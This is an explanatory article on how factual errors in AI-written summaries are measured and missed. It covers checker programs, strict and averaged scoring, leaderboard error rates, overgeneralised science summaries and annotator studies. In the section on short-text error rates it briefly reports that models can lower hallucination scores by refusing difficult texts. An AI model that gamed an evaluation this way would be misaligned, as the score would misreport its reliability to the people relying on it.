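| Fabricated | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports the claim | A golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one, when the record was for all players in a day |
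| Out-dependent | The claim follows only with the help of outside knowledge | A golfer won the Masters, when the source mentions only a green jacket |
| Ambiguous | The label depends on how one reads the sentence | A factory moved because of "protests in 2007", where the date could apply to the protests or to the move |

### Programs that check summaries

Researchers have been trying to automate these steps for years. Older measures mostly count the words a summary shares with one written by a person. The best known, ROUGE, can't detect factual errors, because "trips rose" and "trips never rose" share most of their words.

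Entailment methods compare meaning instead. An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, a program compares its sentences with sentences from the source and combines the scores. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in summaries of novels, names SummaC and AlignScore as examples. These methods can process only a short stretch of text at a time, so they often miss errors in summaries of long documents.

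Other programs use questions to check summaries. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) tests a version in which a language model writes yes/no questions based on the summary. The model answers each question twice, first using only the summary and then using only the source. For the bus summary, one question might be "Did free fares cause the increase in trips?" The answer is "yes" from the summary but "unknown" from the report, so the program flags the claim as unsupported. If the answers were "yes" and "no", it would report a contradiction.

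This method checks only the claims that the questions cover. If the model writes the questions from the source, the method can also test for omissions. "Did the trial stay within its budget?" would reveal that the summary omits the overspend, but many other questions would be about details that a good summary should leave out.

A third approach breaks the text into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and looks each one up. FActScore made this approach popular in 2023. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used FActScore and three similar methods, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact. All four compare the facts with outside sources.

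Current programs for checking summaries of long documents either give a language model the entire source or retrieve the passages that seem most relevant to each part of the summary. Retrieval works badly when the evidence is spread over several chapters. Specialised programs may not be worth the effort, since *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a basic AI judge was competitive with leading detectors, though all had ample room for improvement.

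### One wrong claim or the average

Once every claim has a label, the checker can combine the labels in two ways. Under the strict rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. Alternatively, the checker can report the share of claims that the source supports.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a summary contains 40 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The average will be about 98%, but the chance that all 40 claims are right is 0.98 to the power 40, or about 45%, so more than half of such summaries fail the strict rule.

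| Chance that each claim is right | All 10 claims right | All 40 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | under 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

To have a 95% chance of getting all 40 claims right, the model would need to make no more than about one error per 780 claims. The table also shows that longer summaries fail more often even if the model is just as accurate on each claim, so strict error rates are hard to compare between summaries of different lengths.

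Errors are probably not independent. A model that confuses two characters in a novel may repeat the mistake several times. Suppose 100 summaries contain 40 claims each, and 80 of the 4,000 claims are wrong, so the average accuracy is 98%. If the errors are independent, about 55 of the summaries will contain at least one. If the errors come in groups of four in the same summary, no more than 20 will.

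The strict rule suits a summary that a doctor will act on without opening the source. The average is more useful for comparing models, because it distinguishes a summary with one error from one with ten. Under either measure, a misspelt street name counts as much as a wrong dose unless the checker weights the claims by seriousness.

Some researchers mix the two approaches. One of the programs tested in *LongNovel* passes a summary only if every segment passes. But the benchmark's labels are based on a score for the whole summary, and a score of 3 or more out of 5 counts as free of errors. A summary with a small mistake could therefore fail the program's check and still be labeled free of errors.

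### Support in the source and truth in the world

A claim can be true without the source supporting it. For example, the winner of the Masters Tournament receives a green jacket. If an article mentions only the jacket and the summary mentions a Masters win, annotators will disagree about whether the article supports the claim. Ding and colleagues found that about 9% of summary sentences, averaged across models, needed outside knowledge in this way. They judged about 6% of GPT-5's sentences to be unfaithful. Counting the in-between cases as errors can therefore add as much to an error rate as the clear errors do.

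A claim can also be false even though the source supports it. Suppose the 12% increase in the bus report is a misprint for 1.2%. A summary that gives 12% is faithful to the report but false, and correcting the figure would make it true but no longer faithful. A journalist quoting the report needs the 12% figure, ideally with a note that it looks wrong, while a councillor deciding whether to extend the scheme needs the real one.

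People who write summaries often add things they know. In XL-Sum, a large collection of BBC articles and their summaries, reviewers found that 37% of the English summaries they examined contained information that readers could not infer from the article. Gilhuly and Shahzad point out that these additions would count as hallucinations, meaning content the source doesn't support, if a model had made them. Some of the additions came from journalists' background knowledge, and others were trivial, such as a full name where the article used only a surname.

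Checking summaries only against their source affects comparisons between people and models. Liu and colleagues argue that people tend to add useful context, while models more often make something up. This kind of check counts both as errors. In their tests, the human summaries scored below the models' average on it for only one of the five collections of texts, in which news articles explained scientific papers to the public. When the researchers checked the claims against outside sources instead, the human summaries again scored higher than the models' average.

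### Error rates on short texts

Measured error rates for summaries of short texts range from under 1% to over 20%. In August 2025, a leaderboard run by the AI company Vectara gave a hallucination rate of 0.6% for AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B and 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists much higher rates, including 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.5, 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

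The two lists used different checkers. Vectara's rates came from a detection program, while FaithJudge is an AI judge that is given examples of summaries that people have annotated. A checker that misses many errors will produce low error rates for every model.

The length of the summaries matters too. Those by the leading models on Vectara's leaderboard averaged roughly 60 to 90 words, which leaves room for only a few claims. The 6% rate that Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5 is per sentence. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences, and if errors were independent, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

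Models can also improve their scores by refusing difficult texts. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% on the same leaderboard, but it answered only 89.5% of the requests. Vectara has since introduced a harder benchmark to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Overgeneralised science

Summaries of scientific papers often lose the qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it made a broader claim than the original in one of three ways:

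- it turned a result about particular participants into a statement about a whole group;
- it changed the past tense to the present, so that "lowered the risk" became "lowers the risk";
- it turned a finding into a recommendation.

In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took the drug dulaglutide once a week at one of two doses. Over 26 weeks, their blood sugar control improved more than that of patients given a placebo. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and its claim about safety went well beyond the original's conclusion.

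The newer models in the study summarised 100 abstracts from medical journals. For some of the summaries, the researchers told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Overgeneralised after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
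| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to make broad claims, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, helped. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

These percentages overstate how often a reader would be misled, because Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether claims went further than the original, not whether the broader claims were justified. In one example, a model changed the finding that drinking coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats to say that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would accept this change.

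But the errors were nearly all in the same direction. When given a simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims in 48% of its summaries and narrowed them in 3%. Because these errors don't cancel out, someone who reads many such summaries will get an exaggerated picture of the research.

*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes summaries of medical research that specialists write for other doctors. Its summaries of 100 full-length articles were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain a broad claim. The odds were almost five times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' summaries. The difference in rates is smaller than that. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim, for example, about 68% of the models' would. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate, so their summaries might have compared less well with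 the models'.

All ten models date from early 2025 or before. Some evidence suggests that the tendency continued, but it comes from ratings, not summaries. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated broad scientific statements more highly than either the public or experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such statements for reporting science, while the people in the study clearly disliked them.

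### News answers

The EBU and BBC study tested a harder task than summarising, because the assistants had to find their own sources before answering questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31% of answers, including claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Across all the assistants, 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy and 14% had missing context.

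The accuracy error rate is the most relevant figure for summaries, and it ranged only from 18% to 22% across the assistants. But it includes errors that would be less likely if the user supplied the document. For example, several assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death, in some cases because they relied on old information.

Other errors were of kinds also found in summaries. Gemini misreported a new law against selling and supplying disposable vapes as a ban on buying them. ChatGPT described a French politician as lacking "experience", although the source had referred to a lack of "preparation". In 12% of answers with direct quotations, the quotations had significant problems, such as altered or invented wording.

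The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The journalists knew the subjects well, but their employers had a stake in the results, since the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work.

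The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. More recently, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested how AI handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test does not show how often the chatbots get ordinary news wrong.

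### Books and novels

Reliable error rates for summaries of books are scarce, largely because someone has to read each book to label the errors. Novels are especially difficult because readers have to infer a lot from dialogue, and a remark in one chapter can change the meaning of an event in another.

*LongNovel* avoids some of the labour by planting errors. Its test set contains 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English fiction, each about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Models made some of the errors unintentionally while summarizing the passages. Other errors come from models that were given a good summary and told to spoil it in a particular way, such as by swapping two characters, reversing a cause and its effect, or inventing an event.

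Half of the 600 summaries count as flawed because the researchers balanced the set to test programs that detect errors. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a model makes mistakes when summarising a novel.

### Comparisons with human writers

Studies disagree about whether models summarise as well as people. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which people preferred the models' summaries, and from which Pu and colleagues concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Another study found models roughly equal to professional freelancers at summarising news. Gilhuly and Shahzad reported that summaries from every model they tested, even the now very old GPT-3.5 Turbo, were more consistent with BBC articles than the BBC's own summaries were.

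Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026. They compared summaries written by people with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, videos of academic talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

For 1,820 of the sources, three raters each saw the source and all six summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The raters had passed a test that most applicants failed. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

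The gaps behind these rankings were modest. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than people for coherence. This may help explain the earlier results, because a reader asked for a single overall preference may reward smooth writing and overlook missing content.

The atomic-fact methods also scored the human summaries higher, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. These are differences between scores, so they don't show what share of its claims each model got wrong. The comparison may also favour people. The human "summaries" of the academic talks were the papers' abstracts, written by people who knew far more than the videos contained. Official EU summaries and science news articles are online, so a web search for evidence could find the human summary itself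 unless the researchers excluded it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had an unfair advantage from seeing the human summaries during training. When they repeated the comparison with newly written human summaries, the humans' lead over the models grew.

Much of the disagreement comes from which human writers the models were compared with. The BBC summaries were never meant to contain only what was in the article, so a model can easily beat them on a check against the source. The specialists at *NEJM Journal Watch* were much harder to beat. The choice of models matters too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Liu and colleagues ran their tests, and these may have narrowed the gap. But in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones.

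## Judging a summary without reading its source

People usually read a summary because they don't have time for the source, so many judge the summary on its own. Their only evidence is its wording and what they already know about the subject.

### What shows in the summary alone

Some faults are visible without the source. If a summary gives the recovery rate as "12 of 40 patients, or 45%", at least one figure must be wrong, because 12 of 40 is 30%. A reader can also notice a "she" that could refer to either of two women, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the findings before it. A reader with background knowledge can catch other errors, such as a claim that the first moon landing was in 1996.

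These faults are reasons for suspicion, but the summary may still be faithful to a source that contains the same mistakes.

Omissions and some other errors leave no trace in the summary. A plausible wrong word, such as "March" instead of "May", fits the rest of the text as well as the right one. Dropping a qualification can even make a summary read better, because the remaining sentence is shorter and more direct.

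### Two sources and one summary

Suppose a hospital asks nurses to phone patients the day after they go home. Here are two possible reports on the results, which differ only in their last sentence:

- Report A: "Within a month, 8% of the patients we phoned had returned as emergencies, compared with 12% of the others. Patients over 75 benefited as much as younger ones."
- Report B: "Within a month, 8% of the patients we phoned had returned as emergencies, compared with 12% of the others. Patients over 75 did not benefit."

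An AI summary reads: "Calls from nurses cut emergency returns from 12% to 8%, and older patients benefited as much as younger ones." This summary is faithful to Report A but contradicts Report B.

A reader who has only the summary sees the same words in both cases, so they must give the same verdict. Accepting the summary is right for Report A and wrong for Report B, and rejecting it is the reverse. Reading the summary more carefully doesn't help, because the difference is in a document they haven't opened. Guessing doesn't help either, since a reader who accepts such summaries 70% of the time will accept 70% of the faithful ones and 70% of the unfaithful ones. For errors like this, the reader can lower the false acceptance rate only by rejecting more good summaries too.

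The reader can still estimate how likely the summary is to be right. That depends on how common each kind of report is and how often the model would write this sentence about each. Suppose the model writes it for every report like A and, by mistake, for one in 10 like B. If the two kinds of report are equally common, 10 out of every 11 such summaries are right. But if reports like B are nine times as common, 100 reports will produce 10 faithful summaries and 9 unfaithful ones, so nearly half are wrong.

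The reader therefore judges the summary by prior plausibility, meaning how likely its claim seemed before anyone looked at the source. A doctor can estimate this better than a layperson, but the estimate is still about nurses and older patients in general, not about this report. This method works worst when the source says something unexpected. A reader who expects older patients to benefit will accept a summary that misstates Report B and may doubt an accurate one.

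### How many errors get through

Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain an error that could change what the reader does. A reader without the sources flags 30% of the bad summaries, mostly because of visible faults, and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. With the sources, the same reader flags 80% of the bad summaries and still wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | No check | Summary only | Summary and source |
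|---|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries flagged, out of 100 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Good summaries flagged, out of 900 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Summaries accepted | 1,000 | 880 | 830 |
| Bad summaries accepted | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Share of accepted summaries that are bad | 10% | 8.0% | 2.4% |

A reader without the sources rejects 90 good summaries to catch 30 bad ones, and an accepted summary is only slightly less likely to be bad than an unchecked one. If all the errors were like the one about Report B, the reader would reject good and bad summaries equally often, and 10% of the accepted ones would be bad, the same share as before checking.

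These figures are invented, but anyone can substitute their own. The share of accepted summaries that are bad is b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)], where b is the share of all summaries that are bad, d is the share of bad summaries that the reader flags, and f is the share of good summaries that the reader flags. If 30% of all summaries are bad instead of 10%, for example, then 25% of accepted summaries are bad when the reader doesn't have the sources, and about 9% are bad when the reader does.

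### Experiments on readers without the source

Translation is a good way to study this problem because people who don't know the original language can't check the translation against it. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. Each visitor received four of her messages in Spanish with English translations, judged whether each translation seemed correct, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The second and third translations contained errors.

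In one Spanish message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the faulty translation began with "Write" instead. The right picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed handwritten notes on a wall. A visitor who knew no Spanish could not tell that the translation pointed to the wrong picture.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning. The 63 visitors with no Spanish did not reliably notice any type, including clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the materials. The study might have missed a slight ability in a group this small. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people with no Spanish often relied on a translation because they had no way to assess it, not because they believed it was correct.

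Professionals did much better in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025). Four translators at eBay judged Portuguese translations of travel reviews and help pages without the English originals, and again with them a week later. When they assessed a single translation system, their average rating was 3.7 out of 5 without the originals and 3.8 with them. The researchers classed 325 of the 333 reported errors, or about 98%, as detectable from the translation alone. For example, one system used three different Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China.

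The other eight errors included a mountain ridge described as "incredible" instead of "steep", and a missing sentence that told customers they need an account to bid in an auction. Six of the eight were major.

The 98% figure probably doesn't carry over to summaries. A clumsy translation often lets a professional guess what the original said, while a fluent summary gives fewer clues. A translation should also include everything in the original, so a reader may notice a gap, but a summary is supposed to leave most things out. Even for translations, some verdicts changed when the originals were available. One translator marked 29 errors in a system's output without the English and only 13 with it.

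*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) shows how little the plausibility of an AI's explanation can reveal about whether its answer is right. The study looked at AI answers to questions about images the user can't see. In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photo showed noon, and explained that the shadows suggested the sun was at its peak. A program scored such explanations from 0 to 1 for how well they fitted common sense. On average, explanations of right answers scored only 0.011 higher than explanations of wrong ones.

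A better score combined a check of the explanation's details against the image with a measure of how well the explanation ruled out other answers. Explanations of right answers scored 0.161 higher on it than explanations of wrong ones. In one set of questions, people who saw this score judged the answers more accurately, by 11.1 percentage points, and their rate of believing wrong answers fell by 15.4 points. They still couldn't see the images, but the score gave them the result of a check by a program with access to the images.

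### Reading the summary first

Reading a summary on its own is still a useful first step. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early project on training models with human preferences, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing the post or comparing the summaries, these labelers wrote down what each summary conveyed to them.

This revealed ambiguities that a labeler might have missed after reading the post, because someone who knows the story fills in the gaps without noticing. For example, one human-written summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship". The writer had met the woman at a festival a few days earlier, after a three-year relationship with someone else, but the sentence could easily describe a couple who had been together for three years.

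Stiennon and colleagues wanted a summary to convey a post faithfully to someone who would read nothing else, so the labelers' first impressions were relevant evidence. When the labelers rated separate qualities, they judged coherence from the summary alone but checked accuracy and coverage against the post.

Some evaluators use a substitute for the source. In *Making Science Simple*, Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked two experts to rate AI-generated lay summaries of biomedical articles. Articles in one of the two collections averaged about 7,800 words. The researchers gave the experts each article's abstract and a human-written summary instead of the full article to reduce their workload.

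The experts found many problems this way, and their average rating for factual consistency was only 3 out of 5. But this rating measures agreement with two other short texts. If a detail appeared only in the body of the article, the experts couldn't tell whether the AI summary reported it correctly, and they couldn't notice an important finding that all three texts left out.

### Whether people open the source

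Readers can often open a summary's source with one click. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search pages, link to their sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

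The difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after the researchers accounted for search wording and each person's habits, but the data can't show that the Overviews caused it. The 1% figure may also be slightly low, because the researchers counted clicks on at most three cited sources per Overview. And many people had no need to click, as when someone only wants the spelling of "rhythm".

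Even people whose task is to judge accuracy may not open the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on references most often when using ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. They hovered over references to preview them somewhat more often, but at a rate below 25% for every system. Their satisfaction with most systems was above 4 out of 5. The study was small and preliminary, and the students may already have known some of the answers.

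Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed much more checking in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with answers from a chatbot, half of them wrong. One wrong answer was that elephants, rather than dolphins, were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Participants could consult any source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

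The set-up encouraged checking. Each question came with a search button, participants earned a small reward for accuracy, and people who refused to install the extension couldn't take part. So the split between those who always checked and those who never did may be more informative than the total amount of checking.

Participants were about equally likely to open these websites whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The two-source argument predicts this, since the researchers had made the right and wrong answers similar in structure. People checked less if they trusted chatbots and more if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

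Opening more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily confirm the wrong answer. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the study doesn't show that those tools were the reason.

### What makes people check

Readers who can't check a summary can decline to judge it, but AI seems to make people less willing to do so. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people chose not to commit to an answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When they could earn money for accuracy, the figures were 39% and 7%. The money made people more likely to override wrong advice but did little to restore their willingness to say they didn't know.

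General warnings that AI can make mistakes also had weak and mixed effects, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors. In one study, a standard warning of this kind didn't change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. The review treats doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it as separate things, because people may doubt an answer and use it anyway.

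Citations helped more, probably because they make checking easier, and interfaces that link each claim to a passage make it easier still. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked promising, since it improved checking in three kinds of task. But most of the studies measured only whether people relied on the AI, so there is less evidence about checking itself.

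The museum visitors learned after each choice whether they had picked the right picture, and Xiao and colleagues found that experiencing the effects of errors led people to reconsider using the translation tool again. Readers of a summary seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them what it left out.

### Relying on a tool's track record

A reader could reasonably reply that a tool with a good track record doesn't need constant checking, just as people use a thermometer without testing it every morning. In the hospital example, the model wrote the false sentence for one in ten reports like B. If it did so for only one in 1,000, fewer than 1% of the summaries containing that sentence would be wrong, even with reports like B nine times as common as reports like A.

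But somebody has to build the record by comparing summaries with their sources. Suppose the reader in the earlier calculation flags summaries without seeing the sources, then checks only the flagged ones against them. They will find 30 errors in 1,000 summaries and conclude that the tool's error rate is 3%, when the real rate is 10%. A record based on complaints has the same weakness, because readers rarely complain about errors they can't see.

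A tool's track record helps a reader judge a summary only if it covers the same kind of document. Suppose a tool makes a material error in 2% of its summaries of news stories and 20% of its summaries of contracts. If a company tests it on 900 news stories and 100 contracts, it will find material errors in about 38 summaries, or 3.8%. A lawyer who relies on that figure for contracts will underestimate the risk by a factor of about five. The record should also come from documents of similar length and from the same version of the model, since a new version may behave differently.

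Finally, the record must count the errors that matter to the reader, including omissions and dropped qualifications. It should also include sources with surprising findings, because a tool that tends to replace unusual results with expected ones could do well on routine reports, and a reader who judges by plausibility would be unlikely to notice the replacements.

General trust in AI is a poor substitute for such a record. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

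Specific information about reliability can help if it is accurate. He and colleagues showed people several kinds of score, all labelled "AI confidence", some better calibrated than others. With a better-calibrated score, answers marked 70%, for example, were right closer to 70% of the time. Differences in calibration explained about 60% of the variation in how accurately people judged the answers, although the researchers compared only a few kinds of score. Changing the label but not the numbers made little difference. People seem to follow the number, so a misleading track record could do real harm.

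Even an accurate record of a tool's errors gives only an average. Someone who reads 500 summaries a year from a tool with a 2% error rate will receive about ten bad ones, and can't tell from the record which ten they are.

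## What evaluators miss with the source in front of them

A reader who has the source can catch errors that can't be detected from the summary alone, but many still get through. The reader may skim past the relevant passage, or notice a small mistake and approve the summary anyway.

To count missed errors, researchers need to know where the errors are. Some plant false statements among real ones and see how many readers catch. Planted errors are easy to count, but they may be more obvious than the ones models make. Other researchers take summaries that readers have approved and check them again more thoroughly. This finds errors that models made, but the researchers can miss some too, so the true number may be higher.

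### Crowdworkers who miss obvious errors

Much of the research on summaries relies on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, hired 124 of them to check "hotel highlights", very short AI summaries of what makes a hotel attractive. The workers saw each highlight beside the hotel's description and marked any words that were wrong, misleading or impossible to check. All were native English speakers with good records on the crowdwork site.

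Each worker checked ten highlights, two of which tested attention. One test paired a description of a hotel in Dubai with a highlight about views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed the tests, although passing earned them a bonus.

The workers also marked errors that didn't exist, so they weren't simply approving everything. When experts at the hotel company reviewed 60 of the marked passages, they found nothing wrong with 32. False marks were more common with long descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

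Workers had done better on an easier task that used an older set of highlights. They only had to say what kind of error, if any, a highlight contained, and each worker had one very prominent fabrication to catch. About two thirds caught it.

People did far better still in *PolERo* (2026), a study of how Romanian politicians avoid questions. Annotators classified the type of evasion in each answer and also checked a summary written by GPT-5.4. The researchers had inserted 60 deliberately wrong summaries, and the annotators caught 58. They could hardly skip the original, because they needed to read it to classify the evasion. The annotators flagged none of the other summaries. Either GPT-5.4 made no mistakes or the annotators missed the subtler ones, and a test with planted errors can't show which.

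### Subtle errors in short stories

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used summaries with natural errors. Six language models, all now old, wrote 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words, or about three minutes' reading, so length wasn't the main difficulty.

In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, she agrees, and he announces that her heart is his. He then stabs her and cuts it out to eat. A summary of the story describes someone who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. Annotators who checked the summary sentence by sentence missed the mistake, though it is obvious once someone points it out.

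The share of summaries judged faithful varied widely with the evaluators. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, judged 97% of the summaries faithful, while freelancers from Upwork judged 64% faithful. Subbiah and colleagues also did the task themselves, and report their figure as 45% in one place and 55% in another.

They then compared three more careful methods. In the first, three freelancers labelled every sentence and explained each error. In the second, three of the researchers labelled whole summaries and settled every disagreement by discussion. In the third, three other freelancers labelled whole summaries after reading GPT-4's list of possible errors. The researchers combined the results, removed the false alarms from the third method, and counted 60 of the 96 summaries as unfaithful.

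| Method | Unfaithful summaries caught, out of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers, with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The two zeros mean little, because the researchers accepted every error that the first two methods found. The count would leave out any error that all three methods missed. By the same count, the Mechanical Turk workers flagged only about three summaries, so they accepted at least 57 of the 60 unfaithful ones, a false acceptance rate of at least 95%.

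The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence agreed almost perfectly but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The three researchers gave the same label to only 46% of the summaries before their discussion, but they caught more. Close agreement between evaluators can therefore mean that they all overlooked the same things.

The errors that every method caught tended to concern the main events, while those that some methods missed were often small. In one story, a man turns the heroine down and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes both acts to the same man. Only the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions caught this.

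### Averaging over sentences

A reader may also be too forgiving. Many benchmarks use a single human label for each summary, on the assumption that annotators fail any summary with an unsupported sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people instead call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are.

The benchmarks had no human labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five AI judges mark each sentence 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful. They combined the marks for each summary by taking either the minimum or the mean. If one of a summary's four sentences is unfaithful, the minimum is 0, which is the verdict under the strict rule, and the mean is 0.75. They then measured how strongly each result correlated with the human labels. If people follow the strict rule, the minimum should match their labels better.

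Mistakes by the AI judges could distort this test's result. If a judge wrongly flags one faithful sentence in ten, it will flag at least one sentence in 41% of faithful five-sentence summaries. Each time, the minimum drops to 0, while the mean stays around 0.9. An error-prone judge could therefore make the mean look like the better match even if every annotator had followed the strict rule.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the judges could make before this became a problem. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. They found no limit short of random guessing for DiverSumm and HaluEval. The researchers also labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand, and all five judges stayed within the limits.

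They also looked for individual mistakes in the human labels. They compared up to 25 summaries per benchmark with the source, choosing ones that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges for which the mean matched better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
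|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The manual review found real errors in some summaries labelled faithful. It can't give a total, because it covered only 69 summaries and only errors that all five judges had noticed. The researchers did the review themselves. They couldn't see the judges' verdicts, but they were asked to label only the sentences that all five judges had flagged, so they could tell which sentences the judges suspected.

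The evidence that people average is weaker. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean did better for only three judges, mostly by small margins. A simulation showed that a small margin doesn't rule out averaging. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean would lead by only 0.03 even if annotators had averaged in 60% of cases. So the test can't show whether annotators averaged on those two benchmarks.

The mean did better than the minimum for all five judges on the other two benchmarks, but each benchmark has its own problems. The researchers couldn't label 54% of the AggreFact-Other sentences in their sample, mostly because the software had split the text into fragments. Among the rest, only about 4% of summaries mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, and only mixed summaries can distinguish the mean from the minimum. For two of the judges, the maximum, which passes a summary if any sentence is faithful,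 matched the human labels better than the mean.

HaluEval's labels mostly reflect where a summary came from. It treats existing summaries of news articles as faithful and pairs them with deliberately false ones written by ChatGPT. Many of the errors the reviewers confirmed in HaluEval were stray website text, such as navigation links.

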